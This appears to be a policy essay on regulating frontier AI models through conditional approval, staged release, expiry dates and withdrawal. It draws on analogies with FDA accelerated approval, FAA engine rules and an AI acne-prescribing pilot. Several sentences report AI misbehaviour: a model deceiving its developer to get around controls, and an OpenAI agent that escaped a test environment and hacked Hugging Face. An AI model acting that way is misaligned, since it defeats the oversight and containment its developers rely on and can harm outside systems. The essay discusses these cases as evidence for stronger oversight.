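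Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended the October draft on these grounds. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces his remarks, in which he said that the power to halt a model needs safeguards against abuse, but that the bar for using it can't be so high that nobody ever does. Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, replied that the government already blocks models in practice, as it did with Fable 5, and that a formal procedure open to quick court challenge would be better than an improvised one.

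Mowshowitz has the stronger argument. Officials stopped Fable 5 without any AI licensing law, so refusing to create a formal power would not have protected Anthropic. The October draft might not have protected it either. It barred other agencies from suspending a model, but Cimino said it did not replace export controls, which the government had used to stop Fable 5. A high burden of proof for using a formal power could even encourage officials to act informally instead.

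Some of the safeguards in Anthropic's June framework would address the abuse more directly. The agency would have to hold equally capable models to the same standard and could not favour or disadvantage a developer for unrelated reasons. Developers would also get fast court review. If Anthropic's account of the June order is right, the same-standard rule would have required officials to explain why they stopped Fable 5 but not the other models that could find the same flaws. These safeguards limit favouritism without requiring the government to prove more danger. They would work only if they also covered export controls and similar powers.

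The opposite worry is capture, in which the companies end up controlling the rules. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". One answer is that the June framework would cover only developers with more than $500 million in annual AI revenue or $1 billion in annual AI research spending, so it would impose few direct costs on small rivals.

Under the October draft, developers could pay their evaluators, who would not need a licence. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding audit at the lowest price. In June, Anthropic itself had warned against "evaluator shopping" and suggested that agencies rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks the government could do the assessments itself, perhaps faster and more independently, because there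 are only about five leading developers. In a letter to senators from ARI (2026), a coalition that includes Consumer Reports and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund asked for mandatory independent audits and for standards set by the government, not by AI companies.

### Does "imminent danger" come too late?

People who want a lower bar object most to the word "imminent". A stolen or downloadable model can't be recalled, so by the time an attack is close, blocking the model may achieve nothing. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the FRONTIER Act, points out that developers would have to report several kinds of incident that involve no harm, such as a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but the government could act only on large events. The OpenAI agent that hacked Hugging Face, for example, killed nobody, so officials could have learned a great deal from such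 an incident and still lacked grounds to stop the model.

Cimino compared the October draft to the emergency rules for workplace and chemical hazards, and said the severity limits came from California law and left other legal tools in place. Mowshowitz objected that ordinary hazards don't threaten permanent loss of control over the future, so the government should be able to take a model down before arguing about it.

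The comparison with workplace safety helps the critics. American workplace law treats a danger as imminent if it could reasonably be expected to cause death or serious injury before the ordinary enforcement process could remove it. In 1996 the Supreme Court read "imminent" in a hazardous-waste law to cover a threat that exists now, even if the harm comes later. Congress could similarly define an AI danger as imminent if waiting would leave the government unable to prevent the harm. A model whose developer was about to publish its weights might then qualify long before anyone planned an attack.

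That would fix the timing but leave the required probability unclear. A court could still decide that no one should "reasonably expect" a harm that has a 1 in 20 chance of happening. Congress would have to state how likely the harm must be, preferably with a lower probability for worse harms.

It could also require less proof at first. A short suspension does less damage than a long one if the government is wrong, so the expected-loss rule supports a weaker standard for it, as long as officials use the time to gather evidence. The FRONTIER Act allows a provisional order on a preliminary determination, but the danger must still be imminent. If the first order required only a reasonable suspicion that the model's risk was above a stated limit, Commerce could hold the model in the example for 45 days. It would then have to support a longer order with stronger evidence or let the developer go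 ahead.

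## Conditional approval, staged release and withdrawal

Conditional approval is permission that the regulator can withdraw and that depends on further evidence, monitoring or limits on use. A regulator can accept weaker evidence for a small release or a short suspension because a mistake does less damage.

Suppose that releasing a dangerous product to everyone would cost $99 million and refusing a safe one would cost $1 million. The expected-loss rule then requires 99% confidence, but the regulator has only 95%. A full release has an expected loss of $4.95 million, and a refusal has one of $950,000. A trial release to 1% of users could beat both. If the product is dangerous, the trial costs $990,000 before the regulator notices and withdraws it. If it is safe, making everyone else wait costs, say, $100,000. The expected loss is

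0.05 × $990,000 + 0.95 × $100,000 ≈ $145,000

The trial is worthwhile because it produces evidence that the regulator will act on. Limiting the number of users would not by itself justify a lower threshold. A permanent release to 1% of users, for example, would still need 99% confidence, because it would reduce the benefits as much as the harms.

### How one stage can justify the next

By the zero-failure rule, N uses without a failure show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3/N. If the next stage has M uses, the regulator should be prepared for up to 3M/N failures on average. If it will accept e failures, the next stage can therefore have

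M = eN/3

uses. A regulator that would accept three failures can make each stage as large as all the earlier ones combined. The permitted growth depends heavily on e:

| Failures the regulator would accept in the next stage | Growth in total use at each stage | Stages needed to go from 1,000 uses to 1 million |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 11-fold | 3 |
| 3 | Twofold | 10 |
| 0.3 | 10% | 73 |
| 0.003 | 0.1% | About 6,900 |

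The first two rows might suit a chatbot that sometimes gives bad cooking advice. The last row is closer to what a regulator would want if one failure could kill thousands of people. At that pace, a clean record can hardly justify any expansion, so the regulator would need some other kind of evidence.

Even for minor harms, the calculation works only if later users resemble earlier ones and monitoring catches every failure before the next stage begins. If a harm takes six months to appear, a one-month stage provides almost no evidence about it.

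### Drugs approved before anyone has confirmed the benefit

The FDA has granted accelerated approvals for serious or life-threatening conditions since 1992, originally in response to the AIDS crisis. A company can use a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that stands in for what patients care about. Tumour shrinkage, for example, can stand in for longer life. The U.S. Code's *Expedited approval of drugs for serious or life-threatening diseases or conditions* requires the surrogate to be "reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit".

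Congress kept the substantial evidence standard for these drugs. A company still has to show convincingly that its drug shrinks tumours, but it can rely on weaker evidence that the shrinkage will help patients. It then usually has to run a confirmatory trial to find out whether patients do benefit.

"Reasonably likely" has no numerical definition, but the results suggest one. *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* follows 167 uses of cancer drugs that the FDA approved this way from 1992 to 2022. By August 2024, 102 had full approval, 31 had lost their approval and 34 were still unresolved. The early decisions will have been right 61% of the time if all 34 fail and 81% if all 34 succeed. In practice, the FDA seems to have accepted roughly 60% to 80% confidence at the first stage.

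That may make the pathway look better than it is, because full approval doesn't always mean that patients live longer or better. *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026) cites a study of cancer drugs that were first approved because they delayed tumour growth. A third of those that went on to full approval had not been shown to improve survival or quality of life. The paper also cites an estimate that early access to cancer drugs gained 911,000 patients a total of 263,000 years of life, or an average of about three and a half months each.

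### Late trials and the 2022 reforms

A company that is already selling its drug has less reason to finish the trials meant to confirm that it works. In 2022, the inspector general of the US health department found that 104 accelerated approvals had unfinished confirmatory trials and that 35 of these were behind schedule. Four were more than five years late, one of them by nearly 12 years. The inspector general's *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* estimates that two public insurance programmes, Medicare and Medicaid, spent over $18 billion from 2018 to 2021 on drugs whose trials were overdue.

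Congress changed the law at the end of that year. The FDA can now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it approves a drug, and by the day of approval it must set the trial's conditions, which can include a completion date. The company must report on the trial's progress every 180 days, and the FDA must publish the reports. The agency can use a faster withdrawal procedure if the company neglects the trial, the trial fails, other evidence undermines the drug, or the company promotes the drug misleadingly. The company still gets a meeting and a written appeal, and the public can still comment.

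Recruiting for a trial is harder after approval because patients who can get the drug from their doctor have little reason to risk getting a placebo. The FDA's draft *Accelerated Approval and Considerations for Determining Whether a Confirmatory Trial is Underway* (2025) says the agency generally expects the trial to have begun enrolling patients before approval and to have a realistic completion date. If recruitment is likely to collapse after approval, the FDA may want enrolment to be complete first.

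The delays now look shorter. Dardouri and DiStefano, in *The Scale of Prolonged Uncertainty*, counted 24 overdue trial requirements in January 2026. The median delay was about 4.6 months and the longest was just under five years. Withdrawals have become more common. Kaltenboeck and colleagues report six withdrawals for cancer uses between 1999 and 2021, and 25 since then.

### Twelve years of Makena

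Makena was a hormone injection meant to prevent premature birth. In the early trial that supported it, 36.3% of treated women gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 54.9% on a placebo, according to *Safety review of hydroxyprogesterone caproate in women with a history of spontaneous preterm birth*. The researchers stopped the trial early because the benefit seemed clear. Trials stopped early for this reason tend to exaggerate the benefit, since researchers are most likely to stop when chance has made the results look good.

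The FDA granted Makena accelerated approval in 2011 and required a confirmatory study, which did not verify any benefit. According to the FDA, its drug centre proposed withdrawal in 2020, and the company asked for a hearing, which took place in October 2022. The FDA made its final decision to withdraw the drug in April 2023. Fortune (2023) reported that this was the first time the agency had formally forced a drug with accelerated approval off the market, and that Makena's possible side effects included blood clots and depression.

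Women could therefore get Makena for 12 years, including about two and a half years after FDA staff proposed removing it. Only one company has contested a withdrawal under the new powers, and that case took seven months. This is a clear improvement, though one case isn't enough to show how quickly the FDA could remove a more popular drug.

### Refused twice, then approved

On 6 August 2026, the FDA granted accelerated approval to Tudriqev, a modified virus that doctors inject into advanced melanomas. The agency had refused it in July 2025 and again in April 2026. *How RP1 Plus Nivolumab Overcame Two CRLs to Win Approval in Melanoma* (Doherty, 2026) describes the main trial, in which all 140 patients also received an immunotherapy called nivolumab. The trial had no comparison group. In its first refusal, the FDA said the trial was not adequate and well-controlled, largely because the patients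 were too varied to separate the effect of the virus from that of nivolumab.

The company reported that tumours shrank or disappeared in 33.6% of patients. FDA staff reanalysed the data in ways they considered fairer and got 24.7% and 15.7%. The company expected only 5% to 7% of such patients to respond if they continued immunotherapy. Even the lowest of the three estimates has a 95% interval that starts at 10.1%, so chance is unlikely to explain the result. The staff were worried about bias, for example that a biopsy or surgery might have made a tumour look as if it had responded to the drug.

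An outside panel voted 10 to 3 that the results were meaningful, and a week later the FDA approved Replimune's melanoma drug. The FDA (2026) announced that one patient in four had responded, which is close to the middle estimate. The approval depends on a randomised trial that should report in late 2027 (Gardner, 2026, *Replimune rebounds to win FDA approval of melanoma drug*).

The decision is defensible because these patients had few options and the confirmatory trial had already begun. But it rested on the same trial that had failed the FDA's test twice. The FDA has some reason to take staff objections seriously. The inspector general reviewed 24 accelerated approvals and had concerns about three, all of which the FDA had granted despite objections from its reviewers or advisers. Two of those three drugs are now off the market, according to HHS OIG's *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval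 Pathway Raised Concerns*. If the late-2027 result is poor, the FDA will have to enforce the condition it attached to Tudriqev's approval.

### Approving a device's updates in advance

Conditional approval can also cover changes to a product. In the same 2022 law, Congress authorised predetermined change control plans for medical devices. The maker describes the changes it expects to make, and the FDA reviews them along with the device. The maker can later make those changes without a new application.

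FDA guidance for AI-enabled devices, completed in December 2024, recommends that a plan for changing a device describe each planned change, include a protocol for developing and testing it, and assess its benefits and risks. Suppose a program detects bleeding in brain scans. Its plan might let the company release a version retrained on images from new scanners without a new review, provided that this version finds at least 95% of bleeds in a fixed set of test scans and raises no more false alarms than the old one. The company would need a new review if it wanted the program to detect tumours as well.

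These bounds work because the program has one job, and testing that job can reveal most of the ways an update might make it worse. Retraining a general-purpose model to write better code could also make it better at breaking into computers, and the plan's tests would detect this only if they covered that ability.

A regulator could still write a useful plan for a general-purpose model by sorting changes according to what they could affect:

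- **Stricter filters or shorter answers.** The developer could make these at once and report them later.
- **Retraining.** The developer could release the new version if its scores on an agreed set of dangerous-ability tests stayed within a fixed distance of the scores at the last full review, not the last update.
- **New tools, longer unsupervised work or a wider group of users.** These would need a new decision.
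- **Publishing the weights.** This would always need a full review, because the developer could not reverse it.

Such a plan would save regulators from reviewing trivial updates. But it would limit only the abilities someone thought to test, so it should expire after a fixed period or a large increase in training.

### How twin-engine airliners earned longer routes

For decades, American rules generally kept twin-engine airliners within 60 minutes' flying time of an airport, in case one engine failed. In 1985 the FAA began to allow up to 120 minutes for aircraft and airlines with a good enough record. It later extended the limit to 180 minutes and then further. The longer the route, the more reliable the engines have to be. The limits apply to the rate at which engines shut down in flight across the whole world fleet:

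| Maximum flying time to an airport | Highest acceptable shutdown rate | Chance that the second engine also fails on the way |
|---|---|---|
| 120 minutes | 1 in 20,000 engine-hours | 1 in 10,000 |
| 180 minutes | 1 in 50,000 engine-hours | About 1 in 17,000 |
| 330 minutes | 1 in 100,000 engine-hours | About 1 in 18,000 |

If the engines fail independently, as the last column assumes, aircraft that just meet the limits are slightly safer on the longest diversions than on the shortest. The regulator let airlines use better reliability to fly further, but not to take more risk.

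Under the current rules, approval based on an aircraft's service record normally requires at least 250,000 engine-hours. For the 180-minute limit, the acceptable rate is equivalent to five shutdowns in that time. To be 95% confident that the true rate was no higher, a regulator would need to see at most one shutdown. The FAA does not apply this statistical test. Besides the shutdown rate, it examines the cause of each shutdown and whether the manufacturer has fixed it, which can be more informative than the count.

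Failures with a shared cause are the main threat to the calculation, so the rules limit when airlines can have the same mechanic do the same work on both engines.

The FAA sometimes grants approval without first requiring years of service. It allowed the Boeing 777 to fly 180-minute routes from its entry into service in 1995, after Boeing had put the aircraft and its engines through intensive design checks and simulated airline flights. By then, engineers had ten years of evidence about what made engines shut down on such routes. AI regulators have no comparable record, so they have less reason to skip the early stages.

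### Grounding an aircraft

When the FAA finds an unsafe condition likely to exist in other aircraft of the same design, it can issue an airworthiness directive. This is a legally binding order to inspect, repair or stop flying the aircraft. Most directives call for routine fixes, but an emergency directive can ground a whole fleet.

Two Boeing 787 batteries failed within nine days in January 2013, just over a year after the aircraft entered service. Nobody died, but the FAA grounded the American aircraft, other countries did the same, and none of the world's 50 or so 787s flew passengers again until Boeing had redesigned the battery system. Boeing had estimated that a battery would give off smoke less than once in 10 million flight hours, but the fleet had flown fewer than 100,000 hours. If the estimate had been right, the chance of two such events in that time would have been about 1 in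 20,000, so the regulators had good reason to reject it.

The 787 case went much better than the 737 MAX case, in which regulators grounded the aircraft only after two crashes. The 787's fault became visible before it killed anyone, the fleet was still small, and the authorities knew where every aircraft was.

### An AI that prescribes acne treatments

A pilot that began in Utah in October 2026 lets an AI system from Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (October 2026), the system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. Physicians review decisions after the fact for patients 101 to 500, then check a weekly sample.

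If the first 100 prescriptions contain no serious errors, the state can be 95% confident that the error rate is at most about 3%. After 500 with none, the limit falls to 0.6%. These limits may be low enough for creams that rarely do lasting harm, but they would be far too high for isotretinoin, an acne pill that can cause severe birth defects.

To support a limit of 1 serious error in 1,000 prescriptions, physicians would have to check about 3,000 without finding one. If they checked 20 a week after the 500th patient, the remaining 2,500 would take 125 weeks. The state could get the answer sooner if physicians checked more prescriptions while the number of patients was growing.

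A good rule would also specify what happens after a mistake. With one serious error, supporting the 3% limit takes about 158 patients instead of 100, so the physicians could keep approving every prescription for another 58 patients. A second error might send the system back for changes, and the count would then restart.

The pilot is easier to regulate than a general-purpose model because the system has one task, doctors can recognise a bad prescription, and during the first stage they can stop it before it reaches the patient.

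### The restricted release of Mythos Preview

Anthropic tried a different kind of staging with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. It gave access to selected organisations rather than the public, through a programme called Project Glasswing. These organisations could use the model to find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had similar tools.

The programme showed that finding flaws can be much faster than fixing them. In November, the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger and another 4,866 reported to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026). About 4% of the total were therefore marked as fixed. The ledger may miss some repairs, and not every flaw is dangerous, but a regulator who had widened access only because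 several months had passed would have assumed far more progress than the ledger shows.

A better condition would be based on the repairs themselves. For example, the regulator could allow wider access once maintainers had fixed 90% of the critical flaws reported more than 90 days earlier. It might have to accept a weaker condition if attackers could soon find the same flaws with another model.

The restricted stage can't show how often the public would misuse the model, because the organisations in it were chosen for being trustworthy. A second stage could admit a broader group of users who had proved their identity. Suppose 10,000 people use the model and the developer detects no serious misuse, but its monitoring would catch only half of such cases. The upper limit on the share of users who seriously misuse the model is then

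3 / (10,000 × 0.5) = 6 in 10,000

If the model later had 100 million users, up to 60,000 people could be misusing it within that limit. The clean record alone could not justify a release on that scale. The regulator would also need evidence, such as results from the red-team trials developers already run, that the safeguards could stop determined attackers.

### Where staged release breaks down

Staged release depends on being able to go back a stage. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can switch it off for everyone, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. A regulator can order a developer to take down published weights but can't find every copy. A developer should therefore have to meet the full confidence requirement before publishing weights. It could collect much of the evidence by first offering the same model through its own service, and then test the model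 again without safeguards.

Staged release may also miss the risk of rare catastrophes, because a small first stage will probably pass without one even if the model is dangerous. Regulators can look for near misses instead, such as a model trying to get around its controls. If 1 in 1,000 attempts led to a disaster, limiting attempts to one per million conversations would limit disasters to one per billion conversations. But the 1-in-1,000 figure would be a guess, and a much larger share of a more capable model's attempts could lead to disaster.

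Some of the danger comes before the first stage of release. Developers use new models internally, often to write code and do research, and an approval rule that begins at public release doesn't cover this use. The OpenAI agent that hacked Hugging Face had escaped from a test environment. Thieves can also steal a model before its release. For the most capable models, the first stage should therefore begin with internal use, or during training if tests already show dangerous abilities.

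Finally, regulators find it hard to withdraw a product that people depend on. Elevidys is a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle disease that mostly affects boys. Its confirmatory trial missed its main goal, but the FDA still granted full approval for patients who could walk. After several patients died of liver failure, the agency demanded that shipments stop. Parents campaigned to get the treatment back, and the FDA relented for patients who could walk, as Kaltenboeck and colleagues recount. The parents may have been right about the treatment's value to their children, but the case shows how hard it is to enforce a condition once people rely on a product.

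A regulator that tried to withdraw a widely used AI model would face similar pressure from many more people. Hospitals and companies that had built the model into their work would object to losing it overnight. The regulator could make withdrawal less disruptive by requiring the developer to keep the last fully approved version running. Users could then return to that version, which most could tolerate for a few weeks.

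### Embedded evaluators, incident reports and expiry dates

Amodei and the Hungarian government have both supported putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, which would address the gap before release. Evaluators could see how staff use a new model, which tests it fails and whether the company follows its own limits. They would need the right to report directly to the regulator, and rotating them regularly would make them less likely to identify with the company. For models with published weights, they could help only by warning the regulator before publication.

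Incident reports can give the regulator evidence from many developers. California requires large developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and from January 2027 New York will require reports within 72 hours. For staged release, the regulator would also want reports of near misses and the total number of conversations or tasks, because ten incidents in 1,000 tasks call for a very different response from ten in a billion. Companies that look hardest for incidents will tend to report the most, so punishing high counts would discourage them from looking.

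An approval with an expiry date ends if nobody renews it. Europe's conditional approvals for medicines last one year, and the company has to apply for renewal. An AI approval could similarly lapse after, say, six months unless the developer supplied the promised evidence. This would put the burden of proof back on the developer at each renewal, and the regulator would not have to win a case for withdrawal.

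Renewal could become a formality, especially for a popular model. To prevent this, the regulator should publish the conditions for renewal with the original approval, including how much monitored use it expects, the highest acceptable failure rate and the incidents that would end the permission early. If the evidence is late for a good reason, the regulator could grant one short extension and freeze the number of users until the evidence arrives. Makena's maker could keep selling the drug during the 30 months it argued against withdrawal. Under an expiring approval, it would have had to stop selling the drug when the permission ran out and argue for renewal while the drug was off the market.
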